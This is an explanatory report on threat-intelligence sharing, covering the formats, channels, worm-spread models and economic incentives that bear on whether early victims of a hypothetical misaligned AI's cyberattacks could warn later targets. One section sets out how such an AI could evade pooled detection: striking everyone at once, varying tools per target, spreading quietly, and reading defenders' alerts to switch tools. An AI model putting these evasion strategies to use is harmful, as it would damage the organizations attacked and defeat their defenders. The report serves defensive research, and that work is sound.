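# Threat-Intelligence Sharing and Pooled Detection Against a Misaligned AI

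## What defenders share and how a warning travels

In threat-intelligence sharing, organizations warn one another about attacks on their computer systems. Companies and governments have built channels for these warnings since the late 1990s, with human criminals and spies in mind. If a misaligned AI attacked many organizations, could evidence shared through these channels by the first victims protect the rest?

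A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, here by attacking computer systems. The first attacks in its campaign would hit organizations that mostly cannot see into each other's networks. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how defenders produce threat intelligence, calls this a central difficulty of the field even with human attackers, who reuse an attack on many targets while each victim sees only one instance of it.

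Pooled detection is any arrangement in which one defender's detection of an attack protects others. In a phrase borrowed from the security executive Tony Sager, the 2016 *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* from NIST, the US standards agency, says this allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". Some information about attacks is shared automatically as telemetry, the data that a security product sends to its vendor from customers' machines. The rest stays in the victim's logs until someone turns it into a warning.

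### Indicators and techniques

A warning can contain two kinds of information, indicators and techniques. An indicator is a specific trace of an attack, such as a file fingerprint, an internet address or a domain name. A technique describes how the attacker behaves, such as stealing an administrator's password and then using the company's own remote-management software to move from machine to machine.

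*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with the Pyramid of Pain, which David Bianco published in 2013. The pyramid ranks the things a defender can detect by how hard they are for an attacker to change. At the bottom are hashes, short strings computed from a file's contents. A hash is short enough to email, and it matches one file and practically nothing else, so a recipient can block that file with little risk of blocking a harmless one. But the attacker can change the hash just by recompiling the program. Internet addresses and domain names sit a little higher, because changing them means finding another provider or registering another name, and perhaps editing the malware too. Above them are traces of how the malware behaves, such as the timing of its contact with its server. The attacker's tools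 come next, and the attacker's techniques are at the top.

A victim needs a long investigation to work out an attacker's technique. The description may also fit what legitimate administrators do all day, so the recipient needs trained staff to turn it into a detection that does not raise constant false alarms. Detecting a technique is still worthwhile because it forces the attacker to find another way of working. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for writing detections as high up the pyramid as possible, where they should be harder to evade. Shared material, however, tends to come from the lower levels. According to Paine and colleagues, the open sharing community AlienVault held about 5.5 million hashes of one common type in January 2023, but only 631 entries for groups of attackers, the level that corresponds to combinations of techniques.

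Bianco's ranking assumes that change takes work. A misaligned AI that writes its own code might rebuild its tools for each victim about as easily as a human attacker recompiles a file, and then the tools layer would be little more useful to defenders than the hashes. Techniques could remain more useful, because any attacker still has to break into a network and move through it, and copies of one model may well do so in similar ways. This is conjecture, since the pyramid describes human attackers.

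### One intrusion, step by step

Vasan and colleagues construct an intrusion that helps trace a warning from start to finish. An employee opens a legitimate-looking PDF attachment. A script inside it downloads malware, which contacts a command-and-control server (the machine from which the attacker sends it orders) and starts to scan the internal network. It finds a database service with the Log4Shell vulnerability, which became public in 2021, breaks in through it, and sends gigabytes of data out over an encrypted channel. In the response that follows, machines already detect the intrusion, transmit the warning and do some of the blocking, but people still do most of the work between those steps.

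Three sensors automatically detect different parts of the attack. A sandbox, an isolated machine that opens suspicious files and records what they do, identifies the PDF as malicious. An intrusion detection system flags the traffic to the control server, and monitoring software on the employees' computers logs the scanning.

Recognition is slower, because a person or program has to see that three alerts in three systems belong to the same attack. Researchers have spent two decades on systems that condense millions of logged events into a timeline or graph of an intrusion, but Vasan and colleagues cite an industrial study and a later re-evaluation that both found these systems fall short of what working security teams need. Defenders don't need to establish at this stage whether a person or an AI is behind the intrusion, because the control server is worth blocking either way.

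Next an analyst picks out the details that other organizations can use, such as the control server's address, and leaves out those they can't, such as the names of the infected machines. The two are easy to confuse because they appear in the same logs in the same form. An automatic extractor may also pick up the hash of PowerShell, a standard Windows component that the attacker misused, and a recipient that blocked that hash would disable part of its own network. The analyst also translates behavior into a common vocabulary, usually ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques kept by the nonprofit MITRE. In the constructed case, the break-in through Log4Shell becomes technique T1190, the exploitation of a public-facing application.

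In a small survey, Vasan and colleagues asked 18 practitioners at five organizations how they analyze logs to produce intelligence, and let them choose several answers. Fifteen chose scripts that parse the data, 13 chose manual analysis, five chose machine learning, and three chose large language models.

The analyst then has to delete private details, such as the employee's email address and the internal machine names, while keeping the control server's address and the identity of the flaw. Seventeen of the 18 practitioners named the exposure of sensitive information as a problem in sharing, more than named any other problem. Ordinary redaction software does not solve it, because it detects categories such as "machine name" but not whether the machine belongs to the victim or the attacker. Some details are both private and useful, such as an internal address that may identify the victim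 and also mark the attacker's route. Cautious redaction has a drawback, as Paine and colleagues point out, because an indicator without its context is of little use to whoever receives it.

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), maintained by the standards body OASIS, is a standard format for encoding warnings. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines it as a graph whose nodes are objects of fixed types, including indicator, malware, vulnerability and attack pattern (the STIX term for a technique), and whose edges are relationships between them. An indicator object holds a pattern for software to match against network or computer records, along with the period for which the pattern is valid. For the constructed intrusion, one indicator would match the control server's address, and an "indicates" relationship would link it to the malware. If a second organization later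 saw the same address, it could publish a "sighting" of that indicator, so a STIX exchange can accumulate evidence as well as distribute it. Every conforming program must support JSON, a plain-text data format, so software can read the result without an analyst retyping it. JSON support does not ensure that the graph is filled in correctly, however, and seven of the 18 practitioners listed translation between formats as a difficulty.

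OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* specifies the companion protocol, which carries STIX objects between clients and servers over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that ordinary websites use. OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII* describes two modes: collections, from which a client requests material, and channels, through which a producer would push material to many subscribers at once. Version 2.1 reserves the vocabulary for channels but does not specify the service, so a recipient's software has to request new material, and the interval between requests adds to the delay in receiving a warning.

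Many communities instead exchange warnings through MISP, an open-source platform that stores and correlates threat intelligence and has its own data format. A MISP software library converts between that format and STIX. Luxembourg's national response team, CIRCL, is a main developer of the platform, and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Beyond tools*, lists response teams, sector sharing centers and companies among the users of CIRCL's open-source projects. Senders usually attach a Traffic Light Protocol label, whatever software they use. The labels range from "clear" (pass it to anyone) to "red" (keep it within this exchange).

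The recipient has to decide whether to believe the warning. NIST lists the steps: verify where the file came from and that nobody altered it, using a digital signature or similar means; decrypt and unpack it; pull out the indicators that matter locally; rank them by confidence in the source; and read the handling restrictions. Software can do nearly all of this. But a valid signature shows only who sent the warning, and NIST advises recipients to seek independent confirmation when an alert comes from an unknown source.

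Finally, the recipient blocks the control server's address by adding a rule to a firewall or to the security software on each computer. Paine and colleagues recommend automating this step, but taking into account how much confidence the recipient has in each source. If the control server is a hacked machine that still serves its owner's customers, the recipient may prefer to log or flag the traffic instead of blocking it. The recipient can also search its old records for the address to see whether the attacker has already been in its network.

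Few organizations turn threat intelligence into defensive action without people. The Center for Internet Security's *Threat Integration* gives figures for the sharing center that the nonprofit runs for US state and local governments. The figures predate June 2025, when the center began charging for membership. Of more than 13,000 members, about 4,200 received threat intelligence, some 350 of them through an automated exchange. Only a handful acted on it with no human step.

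### The four channels

The oldest purpose-built channel is the information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, a membership body through which one sector exchanges warnings. The idea comes from the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), in which President Clinton told officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure to create a private center for "gathering, analyzing, appropriately sanitizing and disseminating" information about threats and intrusions. Industry would design the center, which was not to interfere with direct exchanges between companies and the government. The directive suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model: a technical body that collects statistics and has no power to regulate or prosecute. The telecommunications industry had its ISAC by early 2000, according to a fact sheet from NSTAC, the president's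 advisory committee on telecommunications security. The Center for Internet Security counts 20 industry ISACs in the United States. An ISAC's analysts vet material from members, government agencies and commercial feeds, then send members alerts, reports and lists of indicators. The US government also runs a machine-to-machine exchange of indicators, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS).

Public vulnerability databases contain warnings about software flaws. The researcher or vendor who finds a flaw reports it, the flaw receives a number in the CVE system (Log4Shell is CVE-2021-44228), and anyone can read the entry. An alert typically names the affected products, rates the severity and gives a fix or a workaround. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a shorter public list, the KEV catalog, of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. A vulnerability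 entry need not describe the attacker's files or servers, which is an advantage here because a patch blocks everyone who relies on the flaw, human or AI, from any address. It doesn't stop an attacker who has found an unreported flaw.

Security vendors' products form a third channel, which requires the least work from users. When a vendor identifies an attack in telemetry from one customer's machines, it sends an update that protects all its other customers, most of whom never see the indicator involved. Paine and colleagues favor this route because it deals with a threat for the whole user base at once. The Center for Internet Security agrees, based on its experience with members who have no staff to process a feed, but adds that organizations too poor to buy such products are left out. Governments can run similar services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre offers public bodies a filter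 that blocks lookups of malicious domain names, and each new entry covers more than 925 organizations.

Incident reports are the least standardized of the four. A victim, or the firm it hired to investigate, writes an account for a partner company, a government agency or the public. These accounts are mostly prose and can explain techniques, which a list of addresses cannot. Paine and colleagues describe the case of APT33, a group that the security industry believes to be state-sponsored. British officials and companies investigated the group together and circulated nine file hashes and email subject lines, five internet addresses and seven domain names. In November 2021 American, Australian and British agencies published a joint advisory with a thorough description of the group's behavior and 11 further indicators. Someone has to read such a document before defenders can use most of its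 content.

### Participation, time to protection and transfer

Whether warnings from a misaligned AI's first strikes could protect later targets depends on three quantities. Participation is the extent to which defenders contribute and receive warnings; a channel with thousands of readers and few contributors will miss most first strikes. Time to protection is the time between one defender recognizing an attack and others being protected against it. Because it is measured from recognition, even an instant channel doesn't help against an intrusion that every victim overlooks. Transfer is the share of later attacks that a lesson from an earlier attack would stop. In the constructed intrusion, the control server's address has no transfer if the attacker rents a new server for each victim, while the advice to patch Log4Shell stops every later attack that depends on that flaw.

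Improving one of these quantities can make another worse. Defenders can share an address at once, but it may soon be useless, whereas a technique stays useful longer but takes analysts more time to establish. A warning that reaches more defenders may also give each of them less information because, in the experience of Paine and colleagues, people censor themselves more when they share with larger groups and with groups whose members do not know and trust each other.

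## Models of the race between an attack and a warning

Whether a time to protection of one hour is short enough depends on how fast the attack spreads. Researchers have modeled the race between attack and warning since the early 1990s, first for computer viruses that traveled on floppy disks and then for worms, programs that copy themselves across a network without human help. Some of the results below depend on worm-like behavior and may not apply to a misaligned AI, which would not have to behave that way. But the basic calculation of how many targets an attacker reaches before a warning takes effect applies to both.

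### The kill signal and the digital immune system

The early models came from IBM. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes a population of computers that are either infected or clean. Each day an infected computer has some chance of passing the virus on (the birth rate) and some chance that its user finds and removes it (the death rate). If the birth rate is below the death rate, the virus dies out. Kephart's *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* compares this threshold to the one for flu, where a strain dies out if each patient infects 0.9 other people on average but can cause an epidemic at 1.1. In an IBM simulation of 100 machines, a virus with a birth rate five times its death rate spread and then leveled off. Another, with a birth rate 10% below its death rate, reached a few machines and died out.

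A warning can raise a virus's death rate, the rate at which infected machines are cleaned. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, analyzed virus incidents in a large population of PCs and found surprisingly few infected machines in well-protected businesses. They thought a "kill signal" might explain this, meaning that when someone finds an infected machine, people check the neighboring machines too. Abdelaz and Wahba (2002), in *System Dynamic Model for Computer Virus Prevalence*, added such a signal to a standard epidemic model, with each cleaned machine generating one. The signal is a small-scale form of pooled detection, and it depends on someone noticing the virus and on the same check working on neighboring machines.

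Viruses in those years took months or years to become widespread, so people had time to pass the signal on. Kephart did not expect that to last. The internet worm of 1988 had reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines in less than a day, about a hundred times faster than the monthly cycle of antivirus updates. Many customers also ran antivirus software that was more than a year out of date.

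IBM designed a digital immune system in which antivirus software on a customer's PC would flag a suspicious file and send a copy to a laboratory, where programs would work out how to detect and remove the virus and send the cure back. *An immune system for cyberspace* (1997) put the time from sensing an unknown virus to deploying a cure at minutes, but two parts of the design could take longer. A company could choose to have an administrator inspect each file for confidential material before it left the building, and IBM required updates to reach everyone else, on tens of millions of PCs, at least once a day. Swimmer, who had worked on the IBM system, wrote in *Blended malware defence* (2008) that getting a sample to the vendor, analyzing it and distributing an update could still take much longer than the malware took to spread.

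### Worms that leave minutes or seconds

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted an equation to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K the number of others that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start. Then:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

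The number of new infections grows with the number of infected machines and shrinks as the worm runs out of clean ones, so total infections follow an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential. The equation assumes that the worm picks targets at random, that every infected machine spreads it equally fast, and that nobody repairs any machines during the outbreak. A value of K = 1.8 fitted the data, so infections at first doubled about every 23 minutes. When the worm became active again on August 1, K was about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues took this as a sign that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between.

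They also described two designs for faster worms. Their "Warhol worm" starts from a list of potentially vulnerable machines that the attacker compiled beforehand, and its copies divide up the internet so that they rarely try the same address twice. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, it infected nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. Their "flash worm" starts with a list of almost every target. Each copy hands portions of the list to ten others, so seven layers of copying are enough to reach three million servers. Using a calculation of bandwidth and delay rather than a simulation, they estimated that this would take under 30 seconds. At the time, experts identified new worms mostly by writing to a few mailing lists, which took hours at best.

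Staniford and colleagues proposed a cyber equivalent of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the White House had suggested in 1998 as a partial model for sharing centers. It would have sensors across the internet and software agents that could act on a worm's signature (a pattern that identifies it) as soon as the signature arrived. They conceded that people could not communicate fast enough to respond to flash worms, and probably not to Warhol worms either. The Slammer worm soon spread that fast, infecting more than 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes.

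The next year, in *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how quickly any defense would have to react. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying 10 random addresses per second. In the idealized version, every other machine learns of each infection after a fixed reaction time and acts on it at once. This version generously assumes that no infection goes unnoticed. Reaction time here includes detection, so the time to protection, which starts only at recognition, would have to be shorter than the reaction time.

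They compared two kinds of warning. One is a list of infected machines' addresses, which everyone else then blocks. With a reaction time under 20 minutes, this kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. The limit is about 20 minutes because an infected machine that tries 10 addresses per second, out of 4.3 billion, needs about that long to hit a vulnerable one. If the others block it sooner, it infects fewer than one machine on average, which puts the outbreak below IBM's threshold.

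Defenders can instead filter out traffic that matches a signature of the worm's content. This worked with a reaction time of up to two hours, six times as long as address blocking allowed, because one signature stops every copy of the worm, while blocking an address stops only one infected machine. In the previous section's terms, the signature has higher transfer. When the worm was ten times faster, holding infections to 10% required defenders to react within three minutes if they blocked addresses and within 18 minutes if they filtered content. At a hundred times Code Red's speed, defenders had only two minutes to react, even with content filtering.

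Everyone took part in those runs. The results were much worse when Moore and colleagues had only some networks filter, using real data on how the internet's networks connected in 2001. With a two-hour reaction time and three-quarters of customer networks taking part, the Code Red-like worm still infected over a quarter of vulnerable machines. Having the 40 best-connected internet providers filter all the traffic that crossed their networks worked far better, keeping infections under 5%. But against a worm ten times faster, even the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because the worm kept spreading along the roughly 1% of routes that they did not cover.

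### Alerts that the recipient can check

If warnings must take effect within minutes, machines have to act on them without waiting for a person's approval, and one false warning could then make thousands of machines block legitimate traffic at once. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) removes the need to trust the sender by distributing self-certifying alerts, which contain what a machine needs to verify them.

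Some machines serve as detectors. They run common network software under close monitoring that makes it too slow for everyday work, and wait for an attack. When an incoming message takes control of the software, the detector sends out an alert containing the message, the name of the software, and which bytes in the message seize control. A recipient changes those bytes so that a successful attack would run a harmless test function, then sends the message to its own copy of the software in a sandbox. If the test function runs, this shows that the software is vulnerable, even if the alert came from an untrusted sender. If it doesn't run, the recipient discards the alert.

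Next, the recipient traces how its software processed the message and generates a filter against any message that would take the same path. For Slammer, detectors produced an alert in 18 milliseconds, and recipients needed 10 milliseconds to verify it and 24 to generate the filter. Code Red took the longest of the three worms tested, about six seconds for all the steps together.

Costa and colleagues then simulated the spread of alerts among 500,000 machines, with 10 infected at the start. In the Slammer runs, 75,000 of the machines were susceptible. With just one in 1,000 of these acting as a detector, infections stayed under 5%, even when infected machines flooded their neighbors with fake alerts. Once the worm hit a detector, the alert reached almost every vulnerable machine in about 2.5 seconds, while Slammer infections took 8.5 seconds to double.

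Vigilante applies to attacks that hijack a program through the messages it receives. It would work as well against an AI that used such an attack as against a human, because recipients test the software, regardless of who is attacking it. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password sends nothing that a recipient could replay in this way. Most warnings in a long intrusion, such as "this address belongs to the attacker's control server", also have no equivalent of the test function, so recipients must again judge whether to trust the sender.

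### A simple model of the race

The simple arithmetic model below combines what these papers have in common. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let p be the chance that a defender both recognizes an attempted attack and reports it. On average, about 1/p attempts occur before the first warning. Let d be the time in which the total number of attempts doubles, and T the time to protection. Attempts go on doubling while the warning travels, so by the time other defenders have protection their number has reached about

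(1/p) × 2^(T/d)

or the total number of targets, whichever is smaller. Take p = 1/1,000 and d = 10 minutes. If T is 10 minutes, the attacker makes 2,000 attempts before protection. If T is an hour, it makes 64,000.

The warning will not stop all the remaining attempts. Let q be transfer, and a the share of remaining targets that apply the warning (no longer the share of infected machines, as in the worm equation). The number of attempts that sharing stops is then

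q × a × (targets − attempts before protection)

Suppose an attacker has 100,000 targets and reaches 25,000 of them before protection begins. With q = 0.4 and a = 0.5, sharing stops 0.4 × 0.5 × 75,000 = 15,000 attempts. The other 60,000 of those later attempts go ahead, although some may fail for other reasons. The table keeps these values and varies only T.

| Time to protection | Attempts before protection | Attempts that sharing stops |
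|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 19,800 |
| 10 minutes | 2,000 | 19,600 |
| 30 minutes | 8,000 | 18,400 |
| 46 minutes | about 25,000 | about 15,000 |
| 1 hour | 64,000 | 7,200 |
| 67 minutes or more | 100,000 | 0 |

Nearly all the benefit of faster sharing comes from cutting the delay from 67 minutes to 30. A defender who already shares warnings within 30 minutes would stop only 1,400 more attempts with an instant channel, but 18,400 more by doubling transfer. A defender who takes a day would gain nothing from doubling transfer, because no targets would be left. Each doubling of p, through better recognition, helps as much as shortening T by one doubling time, which is 10 minutes here. Because p includes reporting, a victim who recognizes the attack but doesn't report it helps the others no more than one who never noticed it.

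The formula gives averages, but a defender may be unlucky. With p = 1/1,000, there is a 5% chance that the first 3,000 attempts all go unreported, in which case a 10-minute time to protection allows 6,000 attempts instead of 2,000. Moore and colleagues give figures for the 95th percentile of outbreaks because a defense designed for the average worm would fail regularly.

The simulation in Vigilante provides a rough check on the formula. It has one detector per 1,000 susceptible machines, so p = 1/1,000. With T at about 2.5 seconds and d at 8.5 seconds, the formula gives about 1,230 attempts, which is under 2% of the 75,000 susceptible machines. That is consistent with the simulated result of less than 5%.

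### Attackers who expect the warning

The worms in these models follow a fixed program. A misaligned AI could know that its targets share warnings and plan around that. Predicting whether it would strike early or wait requires evidence on AI attacks, but the model shows what it could gain and lose from three ways of planning.

The AI could attack everyone at once. This cuts d to almost nothing, so all 100,000 attempts take place before any warning arrives. T, q and a then make no difference. Vigilante's simulations include a partial version of this attack, and the system became less effective when the worm started from 10,000 infected machines, or 13% of the susceptible population.

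For a worm, the main difficulty of a simultaneous attack is compiling the target list, and Staniford and colleagues thought an attacker could do this with little fear of detection. An AI conducting intrusions would face more difficulties. It would need either enough computing power to run 100,000 intrusions in parallel or simpler attacks that need less attention. It could not try a tool on a few victims and repair it before using it on the rest, so a mistake would spoil the whole campaign. With p = 1/1,000, about 100 defenders would also report the attack at nearly the same moment. Those reports would come too late to prevent the break-ins, but other organizations could still use them to search for an intruder that has not yet achieved its goal.

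It could also use different tools on different targets, which lowers q. In the example with 25,000 early attempts, cutting q from 0.4 to 0.05 reduces the attempts stopped from 15,000 to 1,875. In the extreme case, which Moore and colleagues mention in a footnote, a worm rewrites itself so thoroughly that each infected machine needs its own signature, and content filtering works no better than blocking addresses. For a worm like Code Red, that would cut the permissible reaction time from two hours to 20 minutes.

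Variation also means that defenders need a separate first warning for each tool. Suppose the attacker divides 100,000 targets into 50 groups of 2,000 and uses an unrelated tool on each group, so a warning from one group doesn't help the others. With p = 1/1,000, d = 10 minutes and T = 10 minutes, each group suffers 2,000 attempts before it is protected, so protection comes too late for every target. With the same 10-minute warning, a uniform attack was held to 2,000 attempts in total.

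How hard it is to vary an attack depends on which part the attacker has to change. An AI may need little effort to change the lower levels of the Pyramid of Pain, perhaps including tools. Finding fifty unrelated ways of breaking in is harder, because each needs its own flaw or its own deception. Vigilante's filters exploit this difference. The Slammer filter checks only features that any attack through the flaw Slammer used must have, so it caught every variant of the worm, and an attacker would have had to find a different flaw. The filters for Blaster and Code Red were less complete, and an altered attack on the same flaw could get past them.

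The last possibility is to avoid notice, which lowers p. Staniford and colleagues describe a "contagion" worm that doesn't search for targets. It spreads only over connections that infected machines make in ordinary use, so there is no unusual traffic to detect. To estimate its reach, they counted the remote addresses that exchanged files with one university's users over a file-sharing network in November 2001, and found 9 million. If the worm had started on all the university's file-sharing machines, and one flaw had worked on all the remote ones, it could have reached about that many in a month.

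A quieter attacker is harder to recognize but spreads more slowly. Suppose p falls to 1/20,000 and d rises to a week. On average, someone then first recognizes the attack after 20,000 attempts, which is far worse for the early victims. But starting from a single target, the attacker needs more than three months to make that many attempts, and in the meantime a software update may close the flaw it depends on. Once someone recognizes the attack, a warning that takes a day still arrives after only about 22,000 attempts. Against a quiet attacker, defenders should therefore focus on recognition, since sending the warning a few minutes sooner makes little difference.

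An attacker could spread quietly and then use all its footholds at once. Staniford and colleagues noted that the owner of a contagion worm could abandon concealment to strike rapidly. Defenders would then have neither early warning nor time to react. But the longer the attacker holds each foothold, the more likely someone is to discover it. Suppose an AI sits inside 10,000 organizations for 30 days, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance per day of noticing and reporting it. The expected number of reports is three, and the chance of none is about 5%. These figures are invented too, and the result depends heavily on the daily chance, which nobody knows for an AI intruder.

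### What the models leave out

Models that assume exponential growth may overstate the importance of time to protection. Worms grow exponentially because each victim attacks others. An AI that ran its intrusions from a fixed set of computers would make attempts at a steady rate, and a delayed warning would do much less harm. At 1,000 attempts an hour, a one-hour delay adds 1,000 attempts to the first 1,000, compared with 63,000 in the doubling model. The first version of the Code Red worm spread at a steady rate and never infected many machines, because a bug made its copies work through the same sequences of addresses. If the AI used its victims' computers to run more copies of itself, growth could become exponential again.

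All the models treat recognition as happening at one site. In practice, defenders may recognize an attack only when they combine evidence that looks harmless at each site alone. Rohloff and Basar proved that, for worms that scan at random, a defender who passively watches only local addresses cannot detect a global outbreak quickly without many false alarms, even under ideal conditions. Pooling raw data can therefore raise p, as well as spread the warnings that follow. The constructed model omits this effect, so it understates how much sharing could help against a quiet attacker.

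In other respects the model overstates the benefit of sharing. It leaves out false alarms, which cost recipients money and lower a by making them less willing to act automatically. It also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the warning. Staniford and colleagues worried that an attacker could follow the defenders' analysis if their disease center worked in public. An AI that read its targets' alerts could switch tools as soon as an alert appeared, which would lower q during the campaign.

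The formula counts every target equally, although a break-in at a power company or a software supplier can do more harm than one at a thousand small firms. Williamson and Leveille's *An epidemiological model of virus spread and cleanup* instead calculates the expected cost of an outbreak. Its model follows a virus from unhindered spread, through the distribution of a signature, to the cleanup of infected machines. Cleanup matters even more for intrusions like the one in the previous section, where the theft comes last. A worm's victim is lost once infected, but an organization warned after the break-in can still prevent the theft.

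## Economic models of why organizations hold back

In the model of the race, p is the chance that a defender both recognizes an attack and reports it. Reporting is a choice, and a victim may have little to gain from it, because the attacker is already in its network by the time it can warn anyone. Most of the protection goes to organizations that the attacker hasn't reached yet. The victim also has to pay for the analyst who writes the warning and the lawyer who checks it, and customers or regulators may find out about the break-in.

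Economists call a warning that anyone can read a public good, because its provider can't exclude anyone and one reader's use doesn't leave less for others. People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they can free ride, meaning they can benefit from what others provide without providing anything themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. A bank and a hospital each detect attacks that the other hasn't seen. Sending a warning costs the sender 2 and saves the recipient 5.

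| | Hospital shares | Hospital only receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares | Bank 3, hospital 3 | Bank −2, hospital 5 |
| Bank only receives | Bank 5, hospital −2 | Bank 0, hospital 0 |

The bank is better off by 2 if it stays silent, whatever the hospital does, and the same is true for the hospital. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, when they could have had 3 each by warning each other. With 100 hospitals, the bank's warning would be worth 500 to others, but sending it would still leave the bank 2 worse off.

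Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose that each side stops sharing for good once the other has held back. The bank then compares a single gain of 5 with a gain of 3 in every round, and it does at least as well by sharing if the chance of another round is at least 40%. But the threat to stop sharing works only if the bank can tell that the hospital held back, and a silent hospital may have detected nothing.

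### Free riding on a partner's security spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that firms may hold back information even when sharing it costs nothing. In their model, two firms each choose how much to spend on security and what portion of the resulting knowledge to share. A firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more and as it receives more knowledge from its partner. Each firm minimizes the sum of its security spending and its expected loss from a breach.

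In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 without sharing, and they agree to share half of what they learn. Each then spends $6.67 and receives $3.33 worth of knowledge from the other, so both get the same security for two-thirds of the money.

Suppose the first firm stops sharing. The second receives nothing and goes back to spending 10. It still shares half, so the first firm receives 5 and spends only 5 instead of 6.67. Withholding saves the first firm money because it forces the second to spend more, and the first benefits from part of that spending. The second firm then has no reason to go on sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms are free to choose, neither shares anything.

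If an outside body could enforce sharing, both firms' total costs would fall, but their security might not improve. Under one formula that Gordon and colleagues give, with a potential loss of 100, one unit of shared knowledge cuts the chance of a breach from 10% to about 7%. In another example with the same potential loss, the firm cuts its own security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm accepts the higher risk because it saves more on security than the increase in its expected losses from breaches.

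This matters for pooled detection if the spending firms cut is on detection. If every defender relies on others to notice the first strikes, p falls for all of them, and the first warning comes later.

Gordon and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the sharing organization would charge each member for the other members' actual breach losses, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then bear the full consequences of withholding information. But the organization would need to know every member's losses and how each member's spending affects its chance of a breach, which an ISAC seems unable to obtain.

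### When competitors gain from sharing

Gordon and colleagues left out rivalry between firms. A firm may profit when a competitor suffers a breach, and it may lose customers if its own breach becomes known. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, include both effects in a model of two competitors that choose their security spending and level of sharing, and then set prices. In the model, a firm that shares more has higher expected "leakage costs", meaning the sales it loses if the shared information gets out. Gal-Or and Ghose describe one such leak, in which a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, a US center for security reports, and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

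Sharing can also raise demand, because customers may trust a firm's products more if they know it learns from its competitor's experience. Both firms share some information, though never all of it, when the effect on demand is positive, and share nothing when it is negative.

Under these assumptions, the free-riding result reverses, and more sharing by one firm leads the other to share and invest more. Firms also share more when their products are close substitutes, because greater demand for both products makes price wars less likely, which benefits close competitors most. Larger firms share more because the gain applies to more sales. But the incentive to share weakens if shared knowledge lowers the competitor's cost per sale, since the competitor can then cut its prices.

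Even in this more favorable model, firms share less than is best for society. An ISAC that set sharing levels to maximize its members' joint profits would do better, but would still fall short because it would ignore part of the benefit to customers.

The two models differ largely because of the demand effect, which is most plausible for companies that sell security. A water utility's customers are unlikely to know whether it shares threat intelligence, and most can't switch supplier anyway, so the first model probably fits it better. Evidence to settle the question is limited. Laube and Böhme (2017), in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, surveyed this literature and found that many theoretical papers assume, often without empirical validation, that sharing is beneficial.

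### Making it cheaper or more rewarding to share

A government can lower the sender's cost through liability protection. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing threat data. If this cuts the bank's cost of sending a warning from 2 to 1, the bank is still better off by 1 if it stays silent. The protection changes the bank's decision only if the bank also benefits from sharing. If recipients' analysts help it investigate and this help is worth 1.5, the lower cost turns a loss of 0.5 into a gain of 0.5. Liability protection doesn't prevent bad publicity, and it can't solve the problem that Gordon and colleagues describe, where firms withhold information that is free to share.

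Anonymous sharing reduces the harm to an organization's reputation, but recipients then can't confirm where a warning came from. This matters less when recipients can test the warning themselves, as they can in Vigilante.

Credit systems are meant to reward those who share intelligence. Jollès, Gillard and colleagues (2023), in *Building Collaborative Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, studied ThreatFox, a free platform for indicators that the Swiss project abuse.ch launched in 2021. Anyone can download the indicators without registering. Contributors earn credits for sharing indicators, and earn more for those another user had requested. The credits can't be exchanged for anything, but the site lists the contributors with the most. On Wikipedia, similar symbolic rewards, in the form of badges for new editors, increased the number who stayed active.

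By July 2022 ThreatFox held 767,396 indicators from 106 named contributors and an unknown number of anonymous ones. About 10% of users had supplied around 98% of the material, so the platform attracted a lot of data without solving free riding. This may be good enough for blocking known criminal servers, since one dedicated contributor can serve thousands of readers. It is likely to work less well against first strikes, because a few contributors can't report what happens inside everyone else's networks.

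The evidence that credits cause people to share is weak. Of 105 requests for indicators, 62 received at least one answer. For the malware Formbook, 80% of the domain names that users shared arrived while a request was open. Jollès and colleagues point out, however, that an ongoing attack could have prompted both the request and the answers. They also think the platform's success owes much to contributors who already knew and trusted one another from earlier abuse.ch projects.

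### Clubs and quality scores

A group can instead make contribution a condition of membership. This turns the public good into a club good, which outsiders can't use. If the bank and the hospital receive warnings only when they also send them, each gets 3 if it shares and 0 if it doesn't, so both share.

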